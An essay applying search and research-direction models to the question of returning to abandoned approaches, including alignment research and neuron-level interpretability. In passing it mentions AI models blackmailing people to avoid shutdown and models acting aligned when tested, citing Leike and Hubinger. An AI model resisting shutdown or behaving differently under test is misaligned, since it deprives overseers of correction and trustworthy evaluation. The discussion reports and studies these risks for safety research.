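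An advocate of reopening a heavily worked direction could appeal to this case, but would have to accept that, if the problem is hard, it is so slow to solve that nobody who knew this would pay to start work on it. That is awkward for people who think alignment is worth working on even if it is very hard. A solution to alignment would presumably be worth far more than the cost of starting a research direction, and the lower that cost is relative to the value of a solution, the more likely a ceiling is to exist and the lower it will be.

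### Which dropped approaches the argument favours

The approach with the least work so far always comes first, so a searcher who dropped one approach after 0.3 units of work and another after 1.06 should give the first another 0.76 units before returning to the second. The argument for returning is therefore strongest for ideas that someone tried briefly and left.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar preference by a different route. If we don't know the order of magnitude of the resources that a problem needs, a simple assumption is that each doubling of the total is equally likely to bring success. Suppose that the problem can't need more than y units and that z units have already failed. The chance that one more unit succeeds is then about

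1 ÷ (z × (ln y − ln z))

With an upper limit of 1,000 units, this is about 2.2 per cent after 10 units and 0.4 per cent after 100. The essay applies the formula to whole problems, but the same reasoning would apply to a single direction if we knew as little about what it required. The decline is gradual, and the formula has no ceiling because it leaves out the option of working on a new approach. It also assumes that success is possible within the limit, so it overestimates the chances of ideas that may be flawed.

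Past effort is a reliable guide only if the approaches started out equally likely to be valid. Wu notes that when they did not, the searcher should compare their current breakthrough rates. If the searcher knows that the problem is hard, and valid approaches have a breakthrough rate of 1, it takes ln 7 ≈ 1.95 units of failed effort to lower the expected rate of an approach that started with a 75 per cent chance of being valid to that of an untouched approach with a 30 per cent chance.

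This matters for alignment because researchers don't drop ideas at random. They may drop one early for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as its funding ending or its main proponent changing jobs, or because people who looked at it closely thought it unpromising. In the second case, the lack of past work is partly a sign that the idea was unlikely to be valid from the start, and it may deserve no more work than it got.

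## What would justify a return if the difficulty were known?

A searcher who knows exactly how hard a problem is can still have good reasons to return to a dropped approach. Wu's proof that such a searcher never returns assumes an endless supply of new approaches, all equally promising and independent of one another, with no deadline and no change in tools. If any of these assumptions fails, a return can be worthwhile even when the difficulty is known, so a return is not by itself evidence for the difficulty argument.

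### When only one approach can be right

Suppose a person is searching for a lost object that is in either box A, with probability 0.6, or box B, with probability 0.4, and that a look in the right box finds it half the time. The searcher knows these numbers, so there is no uncertainty about how hard the object is to find.

David Blackwell found the best order for such a search in the 1960s. As Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, state the rule, the searcher should always look next in the box with the highest value of

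p × (1 − α)^m × α ÷ t

Here p is the initial probability that the object is in the box, α is the chance that one look finds it if it is there, m is the number of times the searcher has already looked in the box, and t is the time each look takes. If a look takes the same time in both boxes, they compare as follows.

| Look | Score of A | Score of B | Where to look | Probability of A if the look fails |
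|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.20 | B | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.10 | A | 0.43 |

The searcher returns to A on the third look. After one failed look in each box, the probabilities are back at 0.6 and 0.4, so the searcher keeps alternating and needs 3.4 looks on average. A searcher who looked once in A and then only in B would have a 30 per cent chance of never finding the object.

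Failing to find the object in B raises the chance that the next look in A succeeds from 0.21 to 0.30, because the object must be in A if it is not in B. In Wu's main example, by contrast, the failure of the second approach barely changes the first one's expected breakthrough rate.

An index works here even though a failure in one box changes the probability for the other. A failed look in B lowers only B's score. Converting the scores to current probabilities of success multiplies both by the same factor, so their order stays the same. This shortcut isn't available when the difficulty is unknown, because evidence that a problem is hard changes the chances of success of old and new approaches by different factors.

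A real search of this kind followed the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and two later sonar searches also failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues then combined all the evidence into a map of where the wreck might be (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They estimated that the listening search would have detected a wreck within range with probability 0.77, so its failure made the places it had covered less likely without ruling them out. In 2011 a new search began near the centre of the map and found the wreck within a week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly in 2009.

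This return rested on more than the fact that the wreck had to be somewhere. The beacons might have broken in the crash, and then every pass over the wreck would have failed for the same reason. The estimates that Stone and colleagues used imply a 16 per cent chance of this beforehand. If the wreck was within range of the ships, the silence raised that chance to about 70 per cent. Broken beacons thus correspond roughly to a hard problem in Wu's model. Stone and colleagues made a second map that assumed the beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. They concluded that it would have been better to estimate the wreck's location and the state of the beacons jointly. The searchers in 2011 also had to use a different method, since the beacons' batteries had been expected to last only about 40 days.

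### When one look settles the matter

The lost-object argument requires that someone can search the right place and still miss the object. Benkert and Letina study a researcher with many possible projects, at most one of which can succeed, in *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2025). Examining a project shows for certain whether it is the right one, so the researcher never returns to it.

Failures still make the remaining projects look better. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the projects works, and the researcher has examined half of them without success. The chance that any project works has fallen to 33 per cent, but it is now spread over half as many projects, so each remaining one is a third more likely to be right than it was at the start. The researcher therefore moves on to projects that were too expensive to try before. In this model, a researcher who has started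 never gives up and never returns to an abandoned project.

The searcher in Banchio and Malladi (2025), *Rediscovery*, knows that a good option exists, for example because a competitor has already built the product. The options lie along a line, and neighbouring ones have similar quality. Examining an option has a cost and reveals its quality exactly, so a bad result also rules out nearby options. Banchio and Malladi find a plan with the best possible worst-case result, in which the searcher moves along the line in one direction, becomes more demanding after each disappointment, and always takes the option examined last.

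"Returning" in that model would mean accepting an option found earlier, whereas in Wu's it means putting more work into an approach that has not succeeded. Banchio and Malladi note that their simple plan stops being optimal when the searcher does not know that a good option exists. But a return in Wu's sense can still be justified when the searcher knows that a solution exists, as the person searching the two boxes does. It depends on whether the first attempt could have failed even though the approach was right.

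### When the best ideas came first

When the list of approaches is fixed, returning to an abandoned one can be the best choice even if several could be right. Suppose each box may contain its own object, independently of the other, with the same probabilities as before, and one object is enough. The best order is then A, A, B, A. Failing to find an object in B gives no information about A, but it makes B the worse of the two, and there is no third box to try.

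Researchers can usually think of something new, but it may be less promising than what they tried first. In a section on extensions of the model, Wu points out that this leads the searcher to return to abandoned approaches even when the difficulty is known. As new approaches become less promising, the searcher becomes willing to put more effort into the existing ones before trying a new one.

Suppose the searcher knows the problem is easy, with a breakthrough rate of 2, and that the cost of a new approach is 0.1 and the discount rate is 1, as in Wu's main example. The searcher has two good ideas, each valid with probability 0.75, and every later idea is valid with probability only 0.5. Because the approaches are independent and the difficulty is known, the Gittins index gives the best plan.

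As before, the searcher gives each of the first two ideas 0.79 units, which lowers their index to 0.43. But the third idea has an index of only 0.28, so the searcher returns to the first two and gives each another 0.47 units, for a total of about 1.26. This return is about six times as large as the first return in the example with unknown difficulty. A modest drop in the quality of new ideas can therefore justify a larger return than uncertainty about whether a problem is twice as hard as it looks.

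If some existing approaches started out more promising than others, the searcher should return first to the one with the highest current breakthrough rate, even if it has had the most work.

### When time is running out

A deadline can lead a searcher to return to an earlier idea because a new one would take too long to develop. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, model an entrepreneur who has to solve a problem by a fixed date. The entrepreneur can work on an initial idea, which may be flawed, or look for an alternative. Turning an alternative into a solution takes more time, so one found just before the deadline is almost worthless.

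In one of the paper's examples, a solution is worth 5 and each unit of time spent working subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. The initial idea is valid with probability 0.75 and, if valid, has a breakthrough rate of 0.75. Searching for an alternative and turning it into a solution each succeed at a rate of 1. With a deadline of 6, the model gives the following plan, which holds unless a success interrupts it.

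| Time | What the entrepreneur does | Probability that the initial idea is valid, at the end | Value of finding an alternative, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.27 | Works on the initial idea | 0.71 | 4.49 |
| 0.27 to 4.95 | Looks for an alternative | 0.71 | 2.93 |
| 4.95 to 6 | Works on the initial idea again | 0.53 | 0 |

The entrepreneur learns nothing about the initial idea between dropping it and returning to it. Only the value of finding an alternative changes, because less time is left to use one. A later deadline would delay the return but hardly change how long it lasts, which stays close to one unit of time even if the deadline is very distant.

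Carnehl and Schneider show that the return in their model depends on the deadline, the extra step needed to use an alternative, and the cost of effort. Without a deadline, the entrepreneur may start with the initial idea but leaves it for good. If effort is free and an alternative is worth as much as the initial idea when there is plenty of time, the entrepreneur has no reason to start with the initial idea unless the deadline is close, and so works on it only once.

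They call the first spell of work on the initial idea a "false start". It delays the search for alternatives and lowers the overall chance of success. They compare the final spell to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game.

An alignment team could return to a familiar method because it expects dangerous AI systems within two years, even if it hasn't changed its mind about the method or how hard alignment is. The team would be making a different argument if it said recent failures had shown alignment to be harder than it thought.

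### When the tools have changed

An old failure is weak evidence about what an approach can do with better tools. Suppose an approach initially has a 0.75 chance of being valid and, if valid, a breakthrough rate of 0.05 per unit of effort with the old tools. After five units of effort without a breakthrough, it still has a 0.70 chance of being valid, because even a valid approach would probably have failed at that rate.

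If new tools then raise the rate to 2 for every valid approach, the old approach's expected rate jumps from 0.035 to 1.4. A new approach would have an expected rate of 1.5 but would cost 0.1 to start. At a discount rate of 1, the old approach has an index of 0.58 and the new one 0.43, so the searcher should go back. This holds even if the searcher knows both breakthrough rates exactly and no other approach has failed.

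Neural network research has a well-documented case of a return to a largely abandoned direction. By the 2000s, most researchers had stopped using back-propagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each of a network's numbers, to train plain networks with many layers. These networks did not seem to do better than shallow ones, and the signal that guides the adjustments faded as it passed back through the layers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether such networks did not work or only needed more training time.

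The team trained five networks on graphics cards, which ran the main calculations about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network had 12 million adjustable numbers and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits (0.35 per cent). The previous record, set by a more complicated method, was 0.39 per cent. Training took 114 hours and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor. The team also distorted the training images slightly on every pass, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. Other researchers had already used such distortions in 2003, but this team had enough computing power to train a large network on them.

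The difficulty argument does not explain this return well. Rival methods had brought the error rate down to about 0.4 per cent, so they were not failing. Cireşan and colleagues went back because graphics cards let them run a test that had been close to impossible on ordinary processors.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Graphics cards, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. On this account, the field treated a workable idea as a failure because the hardware needed to demonstrate it did not yet exist.

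New data or a change in the systems researchers study can have the same effect as new hardware. An interpretability method that gave poor results on one generation of AI models may work on the next. AI agents that can do research could also make old experiments easier to repeat.

Success stories like this one do not show how often such returns succeed. People write histories of deep learning because it worked, but a team that retries an old idea with better computers and fails again may publish nothing. Hooker acknowledges that there are few data points and that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

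Large citation studies don't measure how often returning to an abandoned idea succeeds. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measured delayed recognition across tens of millions of papers and found a continuous range, with no natural line between papers recognised late and the rest. The study covers ideas that eventually drew attention, so to estimate the success rate of returns we would also need to count the abandoned ideas that someone tried again without success.

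### How to tell the reasons apart

Returns to an abandoned direction are easiest to misread when they follow failures elsewhere, because there are two different arguments for them. If only one approach can be right, the case for going back gets stronger the more thoroughly its rivals have failed. For example, if an object is in either A or B, and one search of A and five of B have failed to find it, the probability that it is in A is 0.96. If the reason for returning is instead that the difficulty is unknown, very thorough failures elsewhere add little to the case for going back.

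It also helps to ask why new ideas have become less attractive. A researcher who thinks the problem is hard should expect new ideas to be as likely to be valid as the first ones were, but to take longer to succeed. If the researcher has instead used up the best ideas, new ones should be less likely to be valid, but the valid ones should take no longer to succeed than before.

Several reasons can apply at once, as they did in the search for Flight 447, but each leads to a different prediction about when researchers would return and which approach they would choose.

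| Reason to return | When the return happens | Which approach the searcher chooses | Probability that it is valid, compared with when the searcher dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown difficulty | After other approaches have had a fair try and failed | The one with the least past effort, if all began equally promising | Usually slightly higher |
| Only one approach can be right | After rivals have failed, especially if they failed thoroughly | The one most likely to succeed per unit of time, given all the failures so far | Clearly higher |
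| New ideas are less promising | When the next new idea is no longer worth its cost | The one with the highest current breakthrough rate, even if it has had a lot of work | Unchanged |
| A deadline | Shortly before the deadline, even if nothing else has changed | One that is ready to use | Unchanged |
| Changed tools, data or systems | Soon after the change, even if rivals are doing well | One that the old conditions held back | Unchanged, but further work is more productive |

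## Do alignment research directions meet the model's conditions?

Wu's model fits alignment research best where the problem is narrow and a solution is easy to check, such as detecting a lie that researchers have trained an AI model to tell. It fits alignment as a whole much less well, because rival programmes often share assumptions, an abandoned programme can be expensive to restart, and people who lose hope of a technical solution can do other things, such as campaign to slow AI development.

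### Slow ideas and scarce ones

In the basic model, a hard problem has as many valid approaches as an easy one, but they are slower. A problem can also be hard because few ideas would ever work. Wu's more general Theorem 1c covers both cases. In it, each approach's breakthrough rate is drawn at random, from a less favourable distribution if the problem is hard than if it is easy. A flawed approach has a rate of zero, so a hard problem may have slower valid approaches, fewer of them, or both.

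The searcher should still raise the effort threshold as failures mount, and so go back to dropped approaches, if a condition that Wu calls "Difficulty Requires Patience" holds. It requires that a searcher who knew the problem was hard would spend longer on each approach than one who knew it was easy. Slower ideas meet this condition in the basic model, but scarcer ones may not. When the searcher knows the difficulty, the threshold K* solves

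1 + c(r + λ) ÷ (λ(1 − p)) = (λ ÷ (r + λ))·e^(−rK*) + (r ÷ (r + λ) − cr ÷ (pλ))·e^(λK*)

where p is the share of approaches that are valid. A breakthrough rate of 2, a discount rate of 1 and a cost of 0.1 give these thresholds:

| Share of approaches that are valid | Effort threshold |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.72 |
| 35% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 1.24 |
| Below 15% | The searcher would not start |

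A lower share of valid ideas reduces the threshold because the current approach looks hopeless sooner, but it also increases the threshold because a new approach is less likely to be worth the effort. The first effect is stronger when most ideas are valid, and the second is stronger when few are.

Suppose that 75 per cent of approaches are valid if the problem is easy and 60 per cent if it is hard, with the same breakthrough rate in both cases. The condition fails because 0.72 is less than 0.79. Evidence that the problem is hard is then a reason to spend less time on each approach, and the searcher has no reason to return to abandoned ones.

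If only 20 per cent of approaches are valid on a hard problem, the condition holds. With even initial odds that the problem is hard, the first two thresholds are about 0.92 and 1.01, so the searcher returns to approach 1 after approach 2 fails. But the second failure lowers the probability that approach 1 is valid from 0.126 to 0.085, whereas in Wu's main example it raised that probability. The searcher returns only because new ideas have become even less worth trying, not because they may have given up on approach 1 too early.

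If only 2 per cent of approaches are valid on a hard problem, the searcher starts a second approach after about 1.8 units of failed effort and never starts a third. A searcher who faces slow ideas never stops like this, because finding that an approach is flawed is itself evidence of a hard problem only when good ideas are scarce.

### What researchers mean by "hard"

Alignment researchers use "hard" in both senses, and in a third that the model leaves out. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty of alignment, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. These include training on human ratings and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The intermediate scenario requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which sounds like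 slow progress. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable. This corresponds to a breakthrough rate of zero, where the searcher eventually stops trying new approaches.

The third sense appears within the intermediate scenario. Anthropic expected iterating on techniques like Constitutional AI to achieve a lot in a "medium-easy" world, and considered mechanistic interpretability the best bet in a "medium-hard" one. On this view, the difficulty of the problem determines which approaches are valid. The failure of Constitutional AI would be a reason to return to interpretability, but the failure of interpretability would not be a reason to return to Constitutional AI. Wu's searcher can't draw this distinction, because all approaches in the model look equally promising at the start.

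*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post, distinguishes slow progress from scarce effort by estimating person-years of work. The estimates are rough, and the author got most of them by asking language models.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
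| P versus NP, in total (a guess) | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

P versus NP, a famous open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, is hard in the scarce sense because it seems to need a new kind of idea, which money and staff can't reliably produce. People therefore call it harder than Apollo, which was hard in the slow sense, even though it may need no more work than steam engine safety did. The post places alignment between steam engines and Apollo and estimates that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. Its author expects alignment to resemble aviation safety, where engineers add one precaution after another, more than a puzzle with one missing insight.

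Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also seems to have the slow sense in mind. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

The same article describes researchers who have become more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 per cent, down from 40–50 per cent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job the month before, believing that current strategies would be enough and so seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. One reason for Garriga-Alonso's optimism is that models trained on human writing turned out to understand human values fairly well.

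These changes of mind fit the difficulty argument poorly. Wu's searcher learns about the difficulty only from a lack of success, but these researchers learned about it from how AI systems turned out. They also came to think the problem was easier. If difficulty means slow progress, then thinking the problem is easier is a reason to give each approach less time before moving on, so the argument supports a return only for people who now think alignment is harder than they once did.

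Most of the good news, however, concerns systems that people can still supervise. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions had worked very well on current models. One kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. But Leike thought that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand was still an unsolved problem. Someone can therefore be optimistic about current models and still think the rest of the problem is very hard.

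### Programmes that share an assumption

In Wu's model, once the difficulty is fixed, whether one approach is valid does not depend on whether another is. But if two programmes rest on the same assumption and it is false, both will fail, so the failure of one is evidence against the other.

Suppose approaches 1 and 2 share an assumption that is true with probability 0.8. If it is true, each approach is valid with probability 0.9375, independently of the other. If it is false, neither is valid. Each approach is still valid with probability 0.75 overall, as in Wu's main example. If the other values also match that example and each approach has received 1.06 units of failed effort, the beliefs change as follows.

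| | Independent approaches | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 is valid, after it fails | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Approach 1 is valid, after approach 2 also fails | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Problem is hard, after approach 1 fails | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Problem is hard, after approach 2 also fails | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The second failure halves the probability that approach 1 is valid and gives no further evidence that the problem is hard, because one false assumption would explain both failures. Anyone counting failed programmes to show that alignment is hard should therefore first group the ones that could have failed for the same reason. For example, two designs of sparse autoencoder both assume that a sparse combination of features describes a model's internal activity well.

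Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that most alignment plans share a flaw. He expected a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on but its alignment does not. One plan was to train a second system to report what the first has learned, so that developers could correct bad behaviour early. Another was to rely on training to improve a system's goals along with its abilities. Soares objected that both plans assume abilities come mostly from gradual training.

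The essay states Soares's views without fully arguing for them. It presents other people's plans as imaginary dialogues and warns that these may misrepresent the plans. It also makes an exception for John Wentworth's research on whether different minds arrive at the same basic concepts, which Soares thought was at least aimed at the right problem.

If Soares is right, the plans with this flaw would seem to work until the sharp left turn and then fail together. Their failures would come too late to help anyone decide whether to return to an abandoned approach.

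Some programmes are also arguably close to independent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that a more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but not clearly better at keeping its awareness of the test out of its internal processing. If so, training methods that rely on watching behaviour could fail while interpretability succeeds. Independence is more plausible between broad families like these than within one.

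### Can researchers recognise a solution?

In Wu's model, the search ends at the first breakthrough, which the searcher always notices. Researchers may not be able to recognize a solution to alignment as a whole in this way. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires a solution to let people obtain a significant part of the benefits of superintelligent AI agents, and nobody can check this fully before such agents exist. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems arrive. Hubinger's reason is that when a system is smarter than its overseers, they have no reliable way to tell whether its work is good.

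A false success can do more harm than a missed one. Suppose an approach is valid with probability 0.4, and a test passes 90 per cent of valid approaches and 30 per cent of flawed ones. After a pass, the approach is valid with probability 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.18) = 2/3. Wu's searcher would stop at the first success, but an alignment team that stopped here would have a one-in-three chance of relying on a flawed method. Even if alignment is easy, the team therefore has a reason to return to dropped approaches, because it may do better to keep working on alternatives as a safeguard.

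The condition is easier to meet for smaller problems. Leike lists several areas in which researchers can measure progress, such as testing how well a weak supervisor trains a stronger model or having an automated auditor try to provoke bad behaviour. Leike also argues that people only need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves, and that they could read and understand this system's work. Hubinger recommends "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a known way to see whether a method finds or fixes the fault.

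A failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers made little progress in 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Much of their work that year on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves, went into these tasks. Leike doesn't know why the work failed, but the best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the particular tasks for which the team had reliable answers, so the team's techniques had nothing to improve. If so, the failure is weak evidence about both the approach and how hard alignment is, and the researchers need a better test.

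### What it costs to reopen a programme

In Wu's model, the searcher pays for an approach once and can then return to it at any time for free. This assumption matters a great deal because the old approach's only advantage over a new one is that the searcher has already paid for it.

A small reopening cost is therefore enough to prevent the first return in that example. If solving the problem is worth 1, the searcher gains only about 0.001 by going back to approach 1 before starting approach 3. Starting approach 3 at once is better if reopening costs slightly more than that gain, or little more than a hundredth of the cost of a new approach. If breakthroughs on a hard problem are one-eighth as frequent as on an easy one, instead of half as frequent, the gain rises to about 0.04. The first return is then certainly a mistake if reopening costs more than about 0.05, half the cost of a new approach.

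How much work a team must repeat when it returns to an approach depends on who returns and what the earlier team left behind. Wu notes that the main results would still hold if the cost of a new approach were the time it takes to get "up to speed" on it. People who worked on an approach two years ago may need little time. If they have left and never wrote down which experiments failed or why, a new team has to learn almost everything again. That team would need as much time as it would for a new approach, and the old approach also has a record of failure. Published code, data and trained models reduce the time needed, so the difficulty argument is stronger for well-documented programmes.

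### A problem that changes

In Wu's model, the difficulty of the problem doesn't change. Wu leaves to future research the possibility that a searcher's own actions could make the remaining problem harder, but alignment also changes because companies keep building more capable systems.

In late 2025 Hubinger thought researchers had mostly met the easy versions of the alignment problem. Hubinger had earlier estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that training a model to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent as larger models turned out well. Hubinger was more worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, and had earlier estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that this would lead to catastrophe. Hubinger thought researchers had barely encountered this danger. If that was right, the failures and successes up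 to then provided little evidence about the hardest part of alignment.

In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso replied that developers can learn from their mistakes because each model is only slightly smarter than the last, and that each aligned model can help align the next. Hubinger objected that the gap between successive models is growing, since capabilities increase exponentially. Another commenter answered that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, had been rising in a straight line. Both sides agreed that whether the gap is growing depends on the scale used, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

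This dispute affects whether old failures are still informative. If each new model poses about the same problem as the last, a method's failure two years ago is evidence about how hard the problem is today. If the problem keeps getting harder, the method may have failed on an easier version, which would be stronger evidence against the method but a poor guide to the present difficulty.

A dropped approach can also become more productive as models become more capable. Anthropic argued that debate and Constitutional AI can only work on large models, so an early failure on a small one would have been weak evidence against them. This is another case of changed tools, and it justifies a return even if we know how hard alignment is.

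Methods can improve and still fall further behind what is needed. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have been better aligned by several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Two people could agree on how much a method has achieved but disagree on whether it has failed, if one judges it by the systems of its time and the other by later ones.

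### When leaving beats going back

Wu sets the value of the outside option to zero, so the searcher gains nothing by quitting. If quitting is worth something, the evidence that favours old approaches over new ones can also favour leaving the problem altogether.

In the main example, suppose the searcher drops approach 1 after 1.06 units of effort and then learns for certain that the problem is hard. Approach 1 now has a Gittins index of about 0.34, and a new approach has an index of about 0.28. The index is measured as a sure payment, so the searcher can compare the outside option directly with these two numbers.

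| Value of the outside option | What the searcher should do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | Return to approach 1, then try new approaches |
| Between 0.28 and 0.34 | Return to approach 1, then leave |
| Above 0.34 | Leave at once |

If the outside option is worth 0.30, the searcher should return to approach 1 until total effort on it reaches about 1.39 units, then quit. If the option is worth 0.35, the searcher should not return at all. The problem was still worth attempting at first, when the searcher thought it equally likely to be easy or hard, because the whole search was then worth slightly more than 0.35.

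The difficulty argument therefore has to show that an old approach is better than the alternatives to alignment research, as well as better relative to new approaches than it was before. An individual researcher who concludes that alignment is very hard might move to AI policy or leave the field. For society as a whole, the main alternative is to delay or stop the development of more powerful systems. Anthropic's 2023 document says that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario the company might focus on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. *How hard a problem is alignment* concludes that a pause would be the only rational course if alignment turned out to be like P versus NP or impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has already moved from mathematical research towards arguing for a pause.

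A pause is also more valuable when alignment is hard, because continuing without a solution is then more dangerous. Failures in alignment research would therefore make new approaches look worse and the outside option look better, so the searcher would have even more reason to leave than if the outside option were fixed.

But research can continue during a pause. If the pause gives researchers more time, slow approaches can become worth pursuing, including abandoned ones. People and organisations with limited time and money face the sharpest choice between returning and leaving, because they can't do both.

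Garriga-Alonso left for the opposite reason, believing that alignment was easy enough for others to finish. Wu's model can't represent this decision because it has only one searcher, who always finds an easy problem more attractive than a hard one. A field with many researchers may not need another one to solve an easy problem.

### Who pays for a new idea

Even if all the other conditions held, researchers might not follow the best plan, because the people who bear the cost of new approaches may get only part of the benefit. Wu models this problem using an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of a solution's value. The entrepreneur alone bears the cost of developing new approaches, and the investor can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is pursuing. Both want a solution as soon as possible.

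To make the problem tractable, Wu replaces separate approaches with two continuous quantities, breadth (how many approaches the entrepreneur has started) and depth (the average effort on each). Wu's Proposition 5 shows that, when the entrepreneur's share of the value stays fixed over time, the entrepreneur always searches less broadly than would be best for the entrepreneur and investor together, and so stays too long on old approaches. A larger share reduces the problem, but the investor never gives up the whole value, since that would leave the investor nothing.

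In the original model with separate approaches, an entrepreneur who receives half the value but pays the full cost of 0.1 behaves like a searcher who receives the full value and pays 0.2. This raises the effort threshold on an easy problem by nearly half, as in the earlier example of a doubled cost. An entrepreneur whose share is below one-fifth would not pay for even a first approach.

An alignment researcher who changes direction after years on one method bears much of the burden of switching, such as months of learning and a period without publications, while most of the benefit of a solution goes to other people. Researchers may therefore continue with an old method only because switching is hard for them. Those who care about the outcome for its own sake behave as if they received a larger share of the benefit. But journals and funders often reward novelty, which can make researchers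 abandon an approach too early. Wu's model does not include a reward for novelty.

Wu also finds that if both sides know the difficulty, the investor should set the share high at first and lower it over time, because approaches that the entrepreneur starts early raise the chance of success from then on. If they don't know the difficulty, the investor may need to raise the share after a run of failures to keep a discouraged entrepreneur looking for new approaches. These results cover only contracts under which the entrepreneur never stops expanding the search, so they exclude contracts with deadlines.

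Unlike Wu's investor, an alignment funder may be able to see what researchers are doing. It could then use a more direct remedy and pay for the months a team needs to learn a new method or relearn an old one, so that the people deciding whether to switch no longer bear the cost.

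## Why did researchers return to studying single neurons?

By 2023, much of the interpretability field had decided that single neurons in language models were too muddled to study directly. Several groups returned to them in 2026 because they had better tools and newer models, and because Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the original case against neurons, decided that the case rested on a misreading. He also concluded that networks are easier to understand than he had feared, whereas the difficulty argument starts from the belief that a problem is harder than it seemed.

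### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The neurons studied here are in a part of each layer called the MLP. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the current contents of the stream. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can therefore study both what activates a neuron and what it then adds to the stream.

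Tigges, Kowal and colleagues recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that studies of what activates neurons, from 2012 onwards, found neurons that closely matched recognizable concepts. But researchers also kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things, and in 2020 a team including Cammarata and Chris Olah published an apparent explanation. In InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the neuron for cats and cars, a car detector seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. The team took this to mean that the network was storing the car concept in a particular combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition.

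If a network overlaps unrelated concepts because it has run out of neurons, then which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and studying that neuron reveals little. Researchers therefore turned to SAEs, which are meant to undo the overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The model's own neurons were much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which used language models to explain neurons, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

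*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes two further observations that counted against studying single neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, so a description of a neuron in one layer might not help with the next. Facts also seemed to be spread across many neurons, which would make a single fact hard to find or change.

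The low scores showed that people and programs could not describe most neurons in those models with the methods of 2023, but superposition was only one possible cause. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition. The simplest is that the network has enough neurons but doesn't assign one to each concept. Suppose concept A makes two neurons positive, while concept B makes the first positive and the second negative. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover A from the sum of the activations and B from the difference.

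Not everyone stopped studying single neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite work on neurons from most of the years between 2021 and 2026. The direction was dropped in the sense that most new methods and most of the attention went to other research directions.

### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAEs directly and found that neurons had been performing worse partly because researchers were measuring the wrong quantities. The team, from Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, looked for circuits, small sets of internal parts that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

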